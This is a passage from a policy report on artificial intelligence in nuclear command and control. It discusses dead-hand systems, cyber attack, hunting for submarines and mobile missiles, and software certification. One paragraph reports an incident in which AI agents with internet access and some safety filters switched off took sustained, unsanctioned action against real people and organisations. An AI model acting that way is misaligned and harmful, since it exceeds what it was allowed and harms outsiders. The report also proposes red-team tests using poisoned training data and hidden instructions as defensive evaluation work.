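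A leader with Perimeter could instead switch it on and wait. If the warning was false, the sensors would detect no explosions. If it was real, the country could retaliate even if the leader died. Waiting meant losing any missiles the attack destroyed on the ground, but the leader did not have to risk the country's survival on a warning that might be another false alarm. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's conclusion that the Soviets built the system partly "to deter themselves".

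A dead hand should also make it less attractive to kill the leadership first, because doing so gains the attacker very little if retaliation would follow anyway. Kataev thought that the Pershing II missiles NATO deployed in Europe in the 1980s could have no target except the leaders in Moscow, since they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

This second benefit exists only if the attacker knows about the system, but Moscow kept it secret. Thompson attributes the secrecy to habit and to fear that the Americans might disable the system. Secrecy did not undermine the first benefit, because the system could reassure a Soviet leader even if Washington did not know about it.

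It is less clear that Soviet planners used the extra time. Korobushin said that all their calculations for building up forces assumed a launch before the American warheads landed. If so, Perimeter was a backup to launch on warning, not a replacement for it. The argument that such a system has a calming effect is sound in principle, but the effect depends on leaders being willing to wait.

### The proposal for an American version

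Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. The existing command system dates from a time when Soviet missiles would have come from deep inside the Soviet Union, which gave a president time to react. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles shorten that time. Lowther and McGiffin feared that a president might be unable to make a considered decision and send the order, and that an enemy who knew this might be tempted to strike.

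They returned to the idea about five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. They described their proposal as an AI-enabled command system and asked whether the existing system would let a president decide accurately and in time. That sounds more like decision support than automatic retaliation.

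Lowther and McGiffin are right that warning times are shrinking and that a dead president cannot give orders. But Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, waited for nuclear explosions. Lowther and McGiffin are also concerned with the minutes after sensors detect a launch. A machine that retaliated at that point could start a war over a false alarm, which is the main danger of launch on warning, and it would lack the officers who caught the errors of 1979 and 1980.

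Even researchers who are hopeful about AI in nuclear systems mostly reject automatic retaliation. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), see benefits in using AI for many nuclear tasks but insist that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making". They argue that accountable people must make the moral judgment, an objection that would apply even if the software worked perfectly.

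Danilevich gave a more practical answer, telling Hines that the Soviet Union had come to rely on mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could hardly destroy, and on several command centres that could each send the order. Planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage. The United States already has a second-strike capability in its submarines at sea, but it needs a living person with the authority to order retaliation and a way to reach the submarines. Protecting more successors and adding radio links would meet that need with much less risk than a machine that could launch on its own.

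### Testing automated threats on British politicians

A dead hand that answers a nuclear attack is defensive, but a state might also automate a nuclear threat to coerce an opponent in a conventional war. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested how people in Britain would react to such a threat.

In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second, the system is on.

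Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. For the second run, in February 2024, the researchers recruited about 1,060 members of the public and removed a sentence saying that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, since a real system might have an override. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order, again without that sentence.

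The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one:

| Question | First public group | Second public group | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference, about 39% for both |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
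| Chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

These effects are modest, since nine points is about ten of the 117 MPs. In the first public group, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9% under the ordinary one, but overall support for crossing it stayed between 42% and 47%. The 2025 version of the paper also tested a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat of either kind cut support from 54% to 45%, so Putin could have gained a good deal just by making one.

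The results for MPs also fit the theory poorly. According to the theory, automation makes people back down by convincing them that the threat is real, but the MPs backed down without finding it any more likely that Russia would use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment tested neither. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a commentary for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, but they don't mention that each effect was missing in one of the three groups.

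The experiment also made Putin's task easier because all participants were told that the system was real and switched on. In an actual crisis, a government would have to determine this for itself.

### The commitment problem

The reasoning behind automated threats goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then knows that only they can prevent a crash. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the decision to software can make the threat more believable, because software has no fear of dying.

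Automating the launch strengthens Putin's threat only if NATO knows about the system and believes he can't cancel the launch. If he can cancel it, NATO may reasonably expect him to do so at the last moment, and the threat is then not much stronger than an ordinary one. Removing that option would strengthen the threat, but then nobody could correct an error, such as a radar mistaking an airliner for a strike aircraft.

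No leader could know an automatic retaliation system's real error rate in advance, but an example with invented numbers shows how easily errors can cancel the system's benefit. Suppose a crisis carries a 2% chance of attack, and the threat of automatic retaliation halves it to 1%. If the system has a 1% chance of launching by mistake before the crisis ends, the total risk returns to about 2%. If the rival then turns on an equally unreliable system that adds no further deterrence, the total rises to about 3%.

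A state could avoid the danger of an automatic system launching in error by only pretending to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this bluff might work as long as the target thinks there is some chance it is true, and that a demonstration or a public announcement could make it more convincing. Such a claim is easier to believe from Russia because of its history with Perimeter. In August 2025 President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move after Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand online. But a bluff can still lead a rival to raise its alert level or build a real system in response.

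### Who could confirm a denial?

A state without an automated system may also want others to believe that it has none. Unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, Russia has not publicly promised to keep humans in control, but a promise alone would do little to convince them. The Arms Control Association points out that governments have no agreed definitions of human control or accountability mechanisms for it, and proposes a binding agreement and technical talks.

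The most useful institution would probably be a permanent joint commission of technical experts from the rival states. Each state would list the steps between warning and launch at which a person must act. During an exercise, observers would choose one of these steps and the person there would refuse to act, which should stop the order. This test would be decent evidence about the chain of command that the observers saw.

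Observing the normal chain of command would not rule out a second one. Perimeter was built to bypass the normal chain, and an observer at the ordinary command post in Moscow might have seen no trace of it. The commission would therefore also need to ask about hardware. Command rockets need silos and flight tests, and other countries can see the tests. If states had been required to explain unusual launches, the pair of launches in 1984 might have raised questions. A system that used existing radio links would be much harder to detect, and no state is likely to let a rival read its launch software.

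Domestic bodies could fill part of the gap. A law against automatic launch would be more credible if auditors with security clearances could inspect the system and staff could report violations to the legislature without losing their jobs. That could work in a country with an independent legislature, but rivals would have little reason to trust it in Russia or China. If those states denied having a dead hand, the denial would be easier to believe if they had missiles that could survive an attack and several people able to order their use, because they would then have less reason to build one.

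## Threats from outside: cyber attack, shared systems and the search for hidden forces

A state can keep AI out of its nuclear command system and still have less time to decide, or less confidence in what it knows, because of AI elsewhere. A rival might use AI to break into military computers. It might aim AI-guided conventional weapons at satellites and command posts that also have a nuclear role. Or it might use AI to search for the missiles and submarines meant to survive a first strike and retaliate.

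### Cyber attack

Many parts of US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) were built on analogue technology and are only now going digital. An intruder usually has to reach a hard-wired circuit physically to change what it does. Its digital replacement runs software that suppliers write and update, so a flaw can get in at the factory, in an update or through a network. Hays expects digital equipment to make the system faster and more resilient, but also sees new exposure in cyberspace, the radio spectrum and supply chains. The head of Strategic Command formally leads the modernisation, but Hays thinks too many organisations still share responsibility for it.

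There is little public evidence about how vulnerable NC3 is. The *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, states flatly that nuclear weapons can be hacked. Its main evidence is that Congress's auditors found "mission critical" cyber flaws in nearly all the weapons the Pentagon was developing. That finding is alarming, but it also covers conventional weapons and does not show that anyone could get into a launch network. Governments don't publish tests of those networks, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that even the structure of NC3 is opaque and differs between states.

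A hacker launching a missile is the least likely danger, because a false order would have to get past sealed codes, unlocking codes and several people. Blocking a real order, or making officers doubt their displays at a critical moment, would be easier. NTI also worries about a faked attack warning, which should be harder to produce where satellites and radars report separately.

Much more is known about AI's general ability at cyber tasks, which is improving very quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. AISI had previously estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little under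 threefold a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat the faster trend. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 49% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

These abilities also spread quickly. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 that anyone can download, was only four to seven months behind the best closed models. Nobody can monitor the use of a downloaded copy the way a company can monitor customers who use its servers.

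None of this evidence measures the danger to NC3, which runs unusual equipment that outsiders can't practise on. The safest conclusion is that skilled attacks are becoming easier and more common. A system that has been secure partly because few people had the skill to attack it is now less secure, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Defenders can use the same models and have the advantage of access to the designs and source code. But that advantage depends on how fast they can make repairs. If a model finds a flaw in a day and the repair needs a year of testing and certification, an attacker with a similar model has most of a year to find the same flaw. A government can reduce this problem by buying equipment that contains less software.

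AI agents used for defence also need to be contained. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. An agency that uses agents to look for flaws in nuclear software should therefore run them on a copy of the software that is not connected to any other system.

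Other measures are useful however skilled the attackers become. Nuclear networks can stay separate from ordinary military ones, and a backup link can use different hardware and software from the main link so that one flaw does not disable both. Crews can practise working without their computers. NTI also wants governments to give leaders more time to evaluate a warning, which would limit the harm if an intrusion succeeded.

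Even an intrusion that does no damage can be dangerous if the victim discovers it during a crisis. Spies who want to read conventional war plans may enter a network that also carries nuclear orders, and the victim can't easily tell whether they came to read messages or to block them.

### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

The use of the same satellites, networks or bases for nuclear and conventional missions is called entanglement. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, has written the best-known account of its dangers. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* reports an example he gives, which works like this:

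1. Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Europe. US early-warning satellites detect Russian missile launches, which gives missile defences time to prepare.
2. Russia attacks the satellites so that more of its conventional missiles get through.
3. The same satellites would give the first warning of a nuclear attack on the United States. As Acton puts it, "from our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war."

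Washington might then disperse its bombers or raise its alert level, and Moscow could mistake those precautions for preparations to strike first, which could lead to a nuclear war that neither government wants.

In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) calls this mechanism "misinterpreted warning" and also describes a "damage-limitation window". Missile defences and attacks on enemy launchers both depend on good information, so a government that is losing its satellites may think it must act soon or lose its chance to limit the damage from a nuclear war. The government could feel this pressure even if it correctly understood why its rival had attacked the satellites.

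The United States built its early-warning satellites to detect nuclear attacks, but in the 1991 Gulf War they also detected Iraq's short-range Scud missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon then developed a successor system for both purposes, with five dedicated satellites in high orbit and sensors on two others. Using one system for both was economical, but it gave an enemy in a regional war a reason to attack the satellites and sensors that also warn the United States of a nuclear strike.

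AI makes satellites more tempting to attack in a conventional war, because software that turns their data into targets more quickly makes them more useful. Su and colleagues add that AI-enabled conventional weapons could let states without nuclear weapons threaten NC3.

Something close to Acton's scenario has already happened. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which have AI-based guidance, at Pakistani targets. One strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, which supports sceptics who think leaders consider the wider situation before assuming the worst. But this is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can make a considered judgment in 45 seconds and Pakistan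 may have waited to see what exploded.

Commercial satellites could widen entanglement while making it less dangerous. The military satellites that carry nuclear orders are few and expensive, so losing even one matters. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, suggest that large commercial networks such as SpaceX's Starlink could back them up or even replace them. Starlink had more than 5,800 working satellites in April 2024, at about $250,000 each. If it had 30,000, about two dozen would be high above the horizon from any point on Earth, and the company could launch new ones faster than an enemy could easily destroy them. Fetter and Sankaran also suggest putting missile-warning sensors on such satellites.

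Their argument is convincing for attacks that destroy satellites one at a time. It is weaker for a software flaw shared by thousands of identical satellites, or for a nuclear explosion in low orbit, where Hays says Russia may be considering placing a weapon. Conventional forces also use commercial networks heavily, so an enemy would have good reason to jam them from the first day of a war. A commercial network is therefore valuable as an extra route for nuclear messages, once certified to carry them, but a poor replacement for protected military satellites.

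A government can reduce these risks without a treaty by putting nuclear warning and regional missile defence on separate satellites and saying so publicly. An attack on the regional defence satellites would then be less alarming, and an enemy could no longer claim to have hit the nuclear warning satellites for a conventional purpose. The drawback is that the government would have to pay for a second set of satellites.

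Redundancy is easier to add. *Orbital Vigilance* (Stone, 2022) recommends putting missile-warning sensors in several orbits, along with decoys and satellites that can manoeuvre. It also recommends that the United States develop its own weapons against enemy space threats, but those weapons could leave Russia and China with the same fear of being blinded.

The easiest measure is better planning. Governments could require commanders to get high-level approval before attacking any satellite, radar or command post that might have a nuclear role. They could also give warning officers a standing rule to treat the loss of a satellite as a reason to check other sensors, never as proof of an attack. A promise by rivals not to interfere with each other's command networks would do more, but no government can arrange that by itself.

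### Finding missiles on land

Nuclear-armed states protect their forces mainly by hardening them, as with missile silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that the computer revolution has weakened both methods, because accurate weapons can destroy hardened targets and better sensors can find hidden ones. If they are right, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (second-strike capability) is less secure than most governments assume.

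An attacker must detect nearly every mobile launcher, distinguish each from other vehicles, and follow them all at the same time until weapons arrive. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five will survive, and the chance of destroying them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of success against each one.

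Cameras in orbit can't do this, because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold about 30% of the time over land. They checked a year of weather at four American bomber and submarine bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they have been expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to develop and build. It could have produced detailed images of a given area only 20–40% of the time. *Hide and Seek* (2021), MacDonald's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that tracking mobile missiles would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

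Cost may not be an obstacle for much longer. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, though each covers ground at only about a hundredth of the rate of a satellite in the 2007 design. Matching that design's 21 satellites would therefore take about 2,100 small ones, at $11–21 billion before launch and data processing, which a large military could already afford.

Countermeasures are a better reason for confidence, and MacDonald found that many are cheap or already available. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary truck. No one could have picked it out among hundreds of thousands of real trucks, even with the best satellite images. Jammers, decoys and false radio signals could also mislead the software that sorts the data, and generative AI makes convincing false signals easier to produce.

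The software can also fail without an attack. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that was trained to recognise a missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a nearly vertical angle, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. A president who relied on that confidence figure when deciding whether to launch a first strike would make a catastrophic mistake.

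Much depends on how well the missile crews hide. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that other scholars implicitly assume that crews operate poorly and so underestimate how hard their missiles are to track. But real crews may well operate poorly. *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016) notes that a mobile missile travels with guards, and often with a separate warhead crew, whose vehicles and radio traffic can reveal its position. A country could make the convoy smaller by keeping the warhead on the missile, but that raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

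A large arsenal can also make up for poor tracking, because an attacker with many warheads can hit the whole area where a missile might be. Li (2007, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*) doubted that American radar satellites could follow China's mobile missiles continuously, but still concluded that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed because the US arsenal was so large. A country with a small territory and few launchers, such as North Korea, has even more reason to worry.

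### Finding submarines at sea

Missile submarines are harder to find. They have become so quiet that in 2009 a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic. Powerful sound pulses (active sonar) can detect a quiet submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulses from farther away than the searcher can detect it. Radar satellites can in principle spot the surface waves made by a shallow, fast submarine, but according to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

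Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, calculates how long ten American attack submarines would take to search for five missile submarines patrolling 3 million square kilometres of sea near China or Russia. If each searcher moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. Together the ten would need 1,500 hours, or about 63 days, to cover the area once.

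That would be enough if the submarines stayed still, but they move and may enter water that the searchers have already covered. Under the standard formula for a random search, the chance of finding a particular submarine is 1 − e^(−t/T), where t is the search time and T is the time needed to cover the area once. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10%. After 180 days, the chance is about 95% for each submarine and 77% for all five (0.95⁵).

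Stefanick's assumptions favour the searchers, who get no false alarms, meet no decoys or mines, and know which part of the sea each target is in. But they would still have to keep following the first submarine until they had found the last. Searching for both Russian and Chinese submarines this way would occupy 20 of the US Navy's roughly 50 attack submarines when the navy would badly need them elsewhere.

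By the same formula, if AI improved sonar processing enough to double the detection range to 20 kilometres, the chance of finding all five in 60 days would rise from about 10% to 45%. That is a large gain, but far from what a surprise attack needs. To have a 95% chance of finding all five within a day, the searchers would have to cover the sea nearly 300 times faster than in Stefanick's example.

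American submarines patrol an area about ten times larger. Underwater drones could try to follow them in relays, but each drone would have to be within about 10 kilometres of the next to hand over the tracking. Stefanick calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

Former US officials disagree about how long this protection will last. In a ChinaTalk conversation, Chris McGuire said he was "profoundly worried", because AI is good at picking faint signals out of noise and a missile submarine is hundreds of feet long. Pranay Vaddi did not think transparent oceans were close, but said even a 10% increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces. An article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that networks of sensors and AI could make the oceans transparent by the 2030s.

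The technical studies mostly support Vaddi. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) surveyed the technologies that worry people most and found that only one, AI for processing passive sonar, would improve detection, and only gradually. Passive sonar listens without sending out a pulse. Stefanick reports that published AI methods still get worse as the signal gets fainter, so the basic problem remains. They also work best with fixed sensors and years of local data, which a country has near its own coast. In *Statement for the Record*, Erickson (2026) likewise finds that China's submarine detection is improving in its nearby seas but uneven overall. This helps China protect its own missile submarines more than it threatens American ones in the open ocean.

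The sceptics are more convincing about the next few years than about the "coming decades" that Sanchez has in mind, because their studies assess known sensors and algorithms. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could produce practical ways to find submarines and launchers. AI cannot recover a signal that never reaches a sensor, but it might help to invent a better sensor. Even then, a network large enough to monitor an ocean would take years to build, and Stefanick expects that other countries would notice it and have time to respond.

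### Why mistaken fear is dangerous too

A government that expects its submarines to survive an attack can wait to find out whether a doubtful warning is real. If it thinks, even wrongly, that a rival may have found them, it has a reason to launch on warning instead, which leaves only minutes to notice a false alarm.

A lack of evidence only partly eases this fear, because a rival that had learned to track submarines would keep it secret. Su and colleagues quote Chinese researchers who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American technology for tracking mobile launchers. The United States says that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and a retired Chinese rocket force officer said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. But Su and colleagues have found no direct link between AI and this possible shift, and China may have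 other reasons for it, such as the size and accuracy of the US arsenal.

There are alternatives to launch on warning. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, argued for mobile land-based missiles in case AI and new sensors made submarines vulnerable. Having more types of forces costs more, but it makes a single discovery less likely to expose them all, and it doesn't shorten the time for a decision.

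The best first step for a government worried about its hidden forces is to have a team with the latest sensors and AI try to find its submarines and launchers. The team would report to people who don't run those forces. If it failed, leaders would have a better reason to wait during a crisis than a general assurance that their forces are hidden. If it succeeded, the navy could improve its quieting and maintenance, use decoys, or check for hostile submarines following its own out of port, all of which are cheaper than rebuilding a fleet.

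Governments can also change their launch plans. A state whose submarines can survive a first strike could plan to retaliate only after confirming nuclear explosions, and train its leaders to expect that choice. The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does, so its surviving forces should be enough to deter an attack.

A government can also reduce its rival's fear, but this is harder because it means giving up a possible military advantage. American submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines might come close to China's missile submarines, and Beijing could not be sure whether the United States meant to threaten them. The US Navy could lower that risk by keeping away from the missile submarines' likely patrol areas early in a war, but it would lose some chances to sink conventional submarines. Vaddi doubts that Washington would give up the ability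 to find missile submarines, since it would want to be able to do so if a nuclear war began.

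## Certifying an AI component for nuclear use

Separate classifiers for each warning sensor, software that finds routes for launch orders, and briefing tools that show their uncertainty are useful only if someone can tell whether they are reliable. The US nuclear system does this through certification, a formal finding that a component meets the requirements for nuclear use. The NC3 directives are classified, so the best public guide to what a certifier would want to know about an AI model is the Air Force's published rules for nuclear weapon systems and their software.

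### What certification establishes

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, last amended in March 2026) divides certification into two parts. For design certification, officials check that equipment is compatible with the weapon, is safely designed, and has approved safety rules and correct written instructions. For operational certification, a unit must train its people, screen them for reliability and put them through an inspection. Equipment and software that pass go on a master list, and crews may use only certified items in nuclear operations. A manager whose planned change might affect a certified item must write an impact statement, and the certifiers then decide which checks to repeat.

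Software has its own manual, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). It applies mainly to programs that handle "critical signals", such as a message that arms a weapon, releases it or makes it safe again. The main requirements for the most sensitive programs are:

- Inspectors must be able to read and audit all the source code, including any that a machine generated.
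- The program must not be able to rewrite its own instructions.
- An organisation independent of the developer must verify the program with its own tools, without telling the developer how. It also looks for sabotage.
- The version in the field must be identical to the certified one, which inspectors can confirm by comparing the two bit by bit.

People who leave the verifying organisation cannot join the developer's team on the same program for at least three years. The Air Force manual also tells designers to avoid any system with a human merely "on the loop" for arming, meaning one that would automatically take the first step towards arming a weapon unless an operator stopped it.

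Warning sensors go through a different process. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Strategic Command certified an infrared sensor and its ground systems in 2009, and that the manufacturer said this meant the sensor had been shown to provide "timely, accurate, and unambiguous warning data". The magazine also reported that three years later a newer satellite had to complete a trial period in which operators fed its live data into the military's working networks.

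This approach suits closed, stable systems. A coded lock accepts only a few kinds of signal, so engineers can trace what each one does, and their finding remains valid until someone changes the lock.

The software manual covers software that handles critical signals but not software that only advises people, which leaves a large gap for AI. Aircraft mission-planning software, for example, needs no safety design certification, because a person enters the targeting data into the weapon system. That is reasonable if the person checks the data, but an AI planning tool could choose the target and a tired officer could type it in without the tool ever touching a critical signal. Most AI proposed for nuclear decisions would influence them indirectly like this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports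 on a workshop of 30 specialists, found no known agreed US guidance or metrics for judging where AI should be used in NC3.

### What strains it

Commercial software companies often release small updates as soon as the updates pass automated tests. The Department of the Air Force forbids this for nuclear critical software because it would bypass the independent verifier. When developers change ordinary code, engineers can trace which parts the change affects and concentrate their retesting there. Retraining a neural network can alter every number in it, so engineers may have to retest the whole network. Freezing the model avoids this problem, and an older model may do a narrow job well, but freezing also preserves any security flaw that someone discovers later.

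Mixed sensor networks are also difficult to certify because their sensors can change after certification. Hays writes that NC3 modernisation has to fit in with an evolving "hybrid" space architecture, which combines military and commercial satellites. The 2009 certification covered one sensor and its ground systems. In a hybrid network, a commercial operator may replace satellites or change their software at any time, and a classifier trained on the old data might misread the new data, as the Air Force's missile-recognition program did when testers changed the viewing angle.

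The rules for navigation software are a useful precedent for such networks. If a weapon system combines two independent navigation sources that rely on different physics, the sources may not need independent verification, but the program that combines them most likely needs the strictest kind. By the same logic, a program that merged satellite and radar warnings should get more scrutiny than either sensor's classifier.

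A language model's answers can also vary between runs, as they did on most of the crisis questions in the 2026 benchmark. The manual prohibits algorithms that use random execution in software that makes a weapon safe. Engineers can remove the deliberate randomness from a model so that the same input gives the same output on the same equipment, and a frozen model could easily pass a bit-by-bit comparison. But the model can still be unpredictable, because changing one word of the input may change the answer.

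The requirement for readable code is harder to meet, because reading every number in a neural network does not reveal the rule it has learned. A program office can ask for a deviation from a requirement it cannot meet, and a senior official can then formally accept the risk. Neural networks might enter the system through exceptions like this, each of which looks reasonable by itself.

A lack of data makes these problems worse. Participants at the 2025 workshop concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and human oversight is less practical. A large missile attack meets all three conditions.

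### A framework for the Pentagon

A policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard way to assess AI for use in NC3 and in maintaining the warhead stockpile. It divides the work as follows:

| Stage | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the framework | The Pentagon's nuclear deterrence and policy offices, Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads | Agree on standard guidance for assessing risk |
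| Assessing each use | The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, with Strategic Command | Run the assessment before AI goes into a system, with technical advice from DARPA and the NNSA |
| Deciding | The Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the defence and energy departments' work on nuclear weapons | Weigh AI risks alongside other modernisation choices |

DARPA and the digital office would join the council or one of its subcommittees, because its current members lack expertise in AI.

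The memo suggests three kinds of test. The first measures how often a model confidently produces false information, under a wide range of realistic conditions and with data like those it would handle in service. Much of that data would be classified, so public test scores are a poor substitute. In the second, real operators use the tool, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they trust it too much. In the third, a team attacks the system with known methods, such as corrupted training data or hidden instructions, and observes how the software and its operators respond.

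The operator test is the most valuable, because a tool that is accurate by itself can still make its users worse at noticing errors. But the memo sets no pass mark and doesn't say who could block a tool that failed. It also gives no role to the Air Force Safety Center, which already certifies the safety of nuclear designs. The simplest remedy would be to add the tests to the certification plan that each new item has to satisfy, so that an item that failed would stay off the master list.

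The workshop report would add an earlier step of checking whether something simpler could do the job. A change in doctrine or organisation, for example, might be a less risky way to give the president more time, which is a common argument for AI. Participants also pointed out that much of NC3 is too old to run AI yet, so the government has time to write the rules first. NC3 is so large that officials would have to start with the most dangerous uses.

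### From rules about people to limits on risk

The framework above tests individual tools. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a War on the Rocks article, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch for the command system as a whole, and design everything in it to stay below that limit. They argue that requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that this risk is low, because people may trust a false output or fail to keep up with a fast system.

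The model is the regulation of civil nuclear power. American regulators at first required particular safety features, such as backup systems, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A government study in 1975 began to quantify the risks, and regulators expanded this work after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. Rules of this kind require a result and leave the method open. The commission's example is a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device.

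For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest a limit such as 1 accidental launch in 10,000,000 years. They seem to mean this limit to apply to each nuclear-armed state separately. If all nine states were at the limit, the chance of at least one accidental launch in a century would be about 1 in 11,000.

Engineers calculate such risks using probabilistic risk assessment. They use event trees to trace what could happen after something goes wrong, and fault trees to trace a disaster back to its possible causes. If a disaster requires several independent failures, they multiply the probabilities of those failures, as they do for a warhead's safety subsystems. They add the probabilities if any one of several rare failures would be enough.

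In this example, which uses invented numbers, the disaster is an accidental launch. It happens only if a false warning gets past every check and a leader launches because of it. The false warning can come from an AI model, which reports a nonexistent threat once a year, or from a hardware fault, which occurs once every ten years. An automatic comparison with the raw sensor data misses 1 false warning in 100, and the duty officers also miss 1 in 100.

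- invented threats that get through: 1 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.0001 a year
- hardware faults that get through: 0.1 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.00001 a year
- false warnings of either kind: 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011 a year
- launches, if leaders act on 1 such warning in 1,000: 0.00011 × 1/1,000 = 0.00000011 a year

That is about 1 in 9 million a year, slightly above the limit. The tree also shows that the AI model causes about 91% of the risk, so the model is the place to look for an improvement. Without the model, the figure would be 1 in 100 million a year.

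If the officers' screens get their data from the same AI model, and so the officers miss half of the invented threats that the automatic check misses, the total rises to about 1 in 200,000 a year, or 50 times the limit. As with the warning sensors, a shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of a second check. Reactors have the same weakness, as at Fukushima in 2011, when a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators.

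The least reliable number in the example is the leader's 1 in 1,000, because engineers cannot measure a leader's judgment the way they measure switch failures. If the true figure were 1 in 10, the total risk would be 100 times higher. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method deals poorly with human and organisational factors, and would still require several layers of protection.

Risk assessment is therefore better for comparing designs than for proving that a state has met an absolute limit. If a leader would respond in the same way to warnings from either of two designs, the unknown figure cancels out. An engineer can then say that one design is ten times riskier than the other without knowing how risky either is.

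Saltini and Pan also want the United States and China to agree on numerical safety goals. This would be very hard to verify, because each side would calculate its own risk from secret data. They are right that a human in the loop is not enough, but they go too far in calling promises of human control little more than "an illusion of safety". Their own example includes a person checking the source data as a safeguard. States should keep the rule about human approval alongside any numerical limit, because its value doesn't depend on correct probability estimates.

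### How many tests would be enough?

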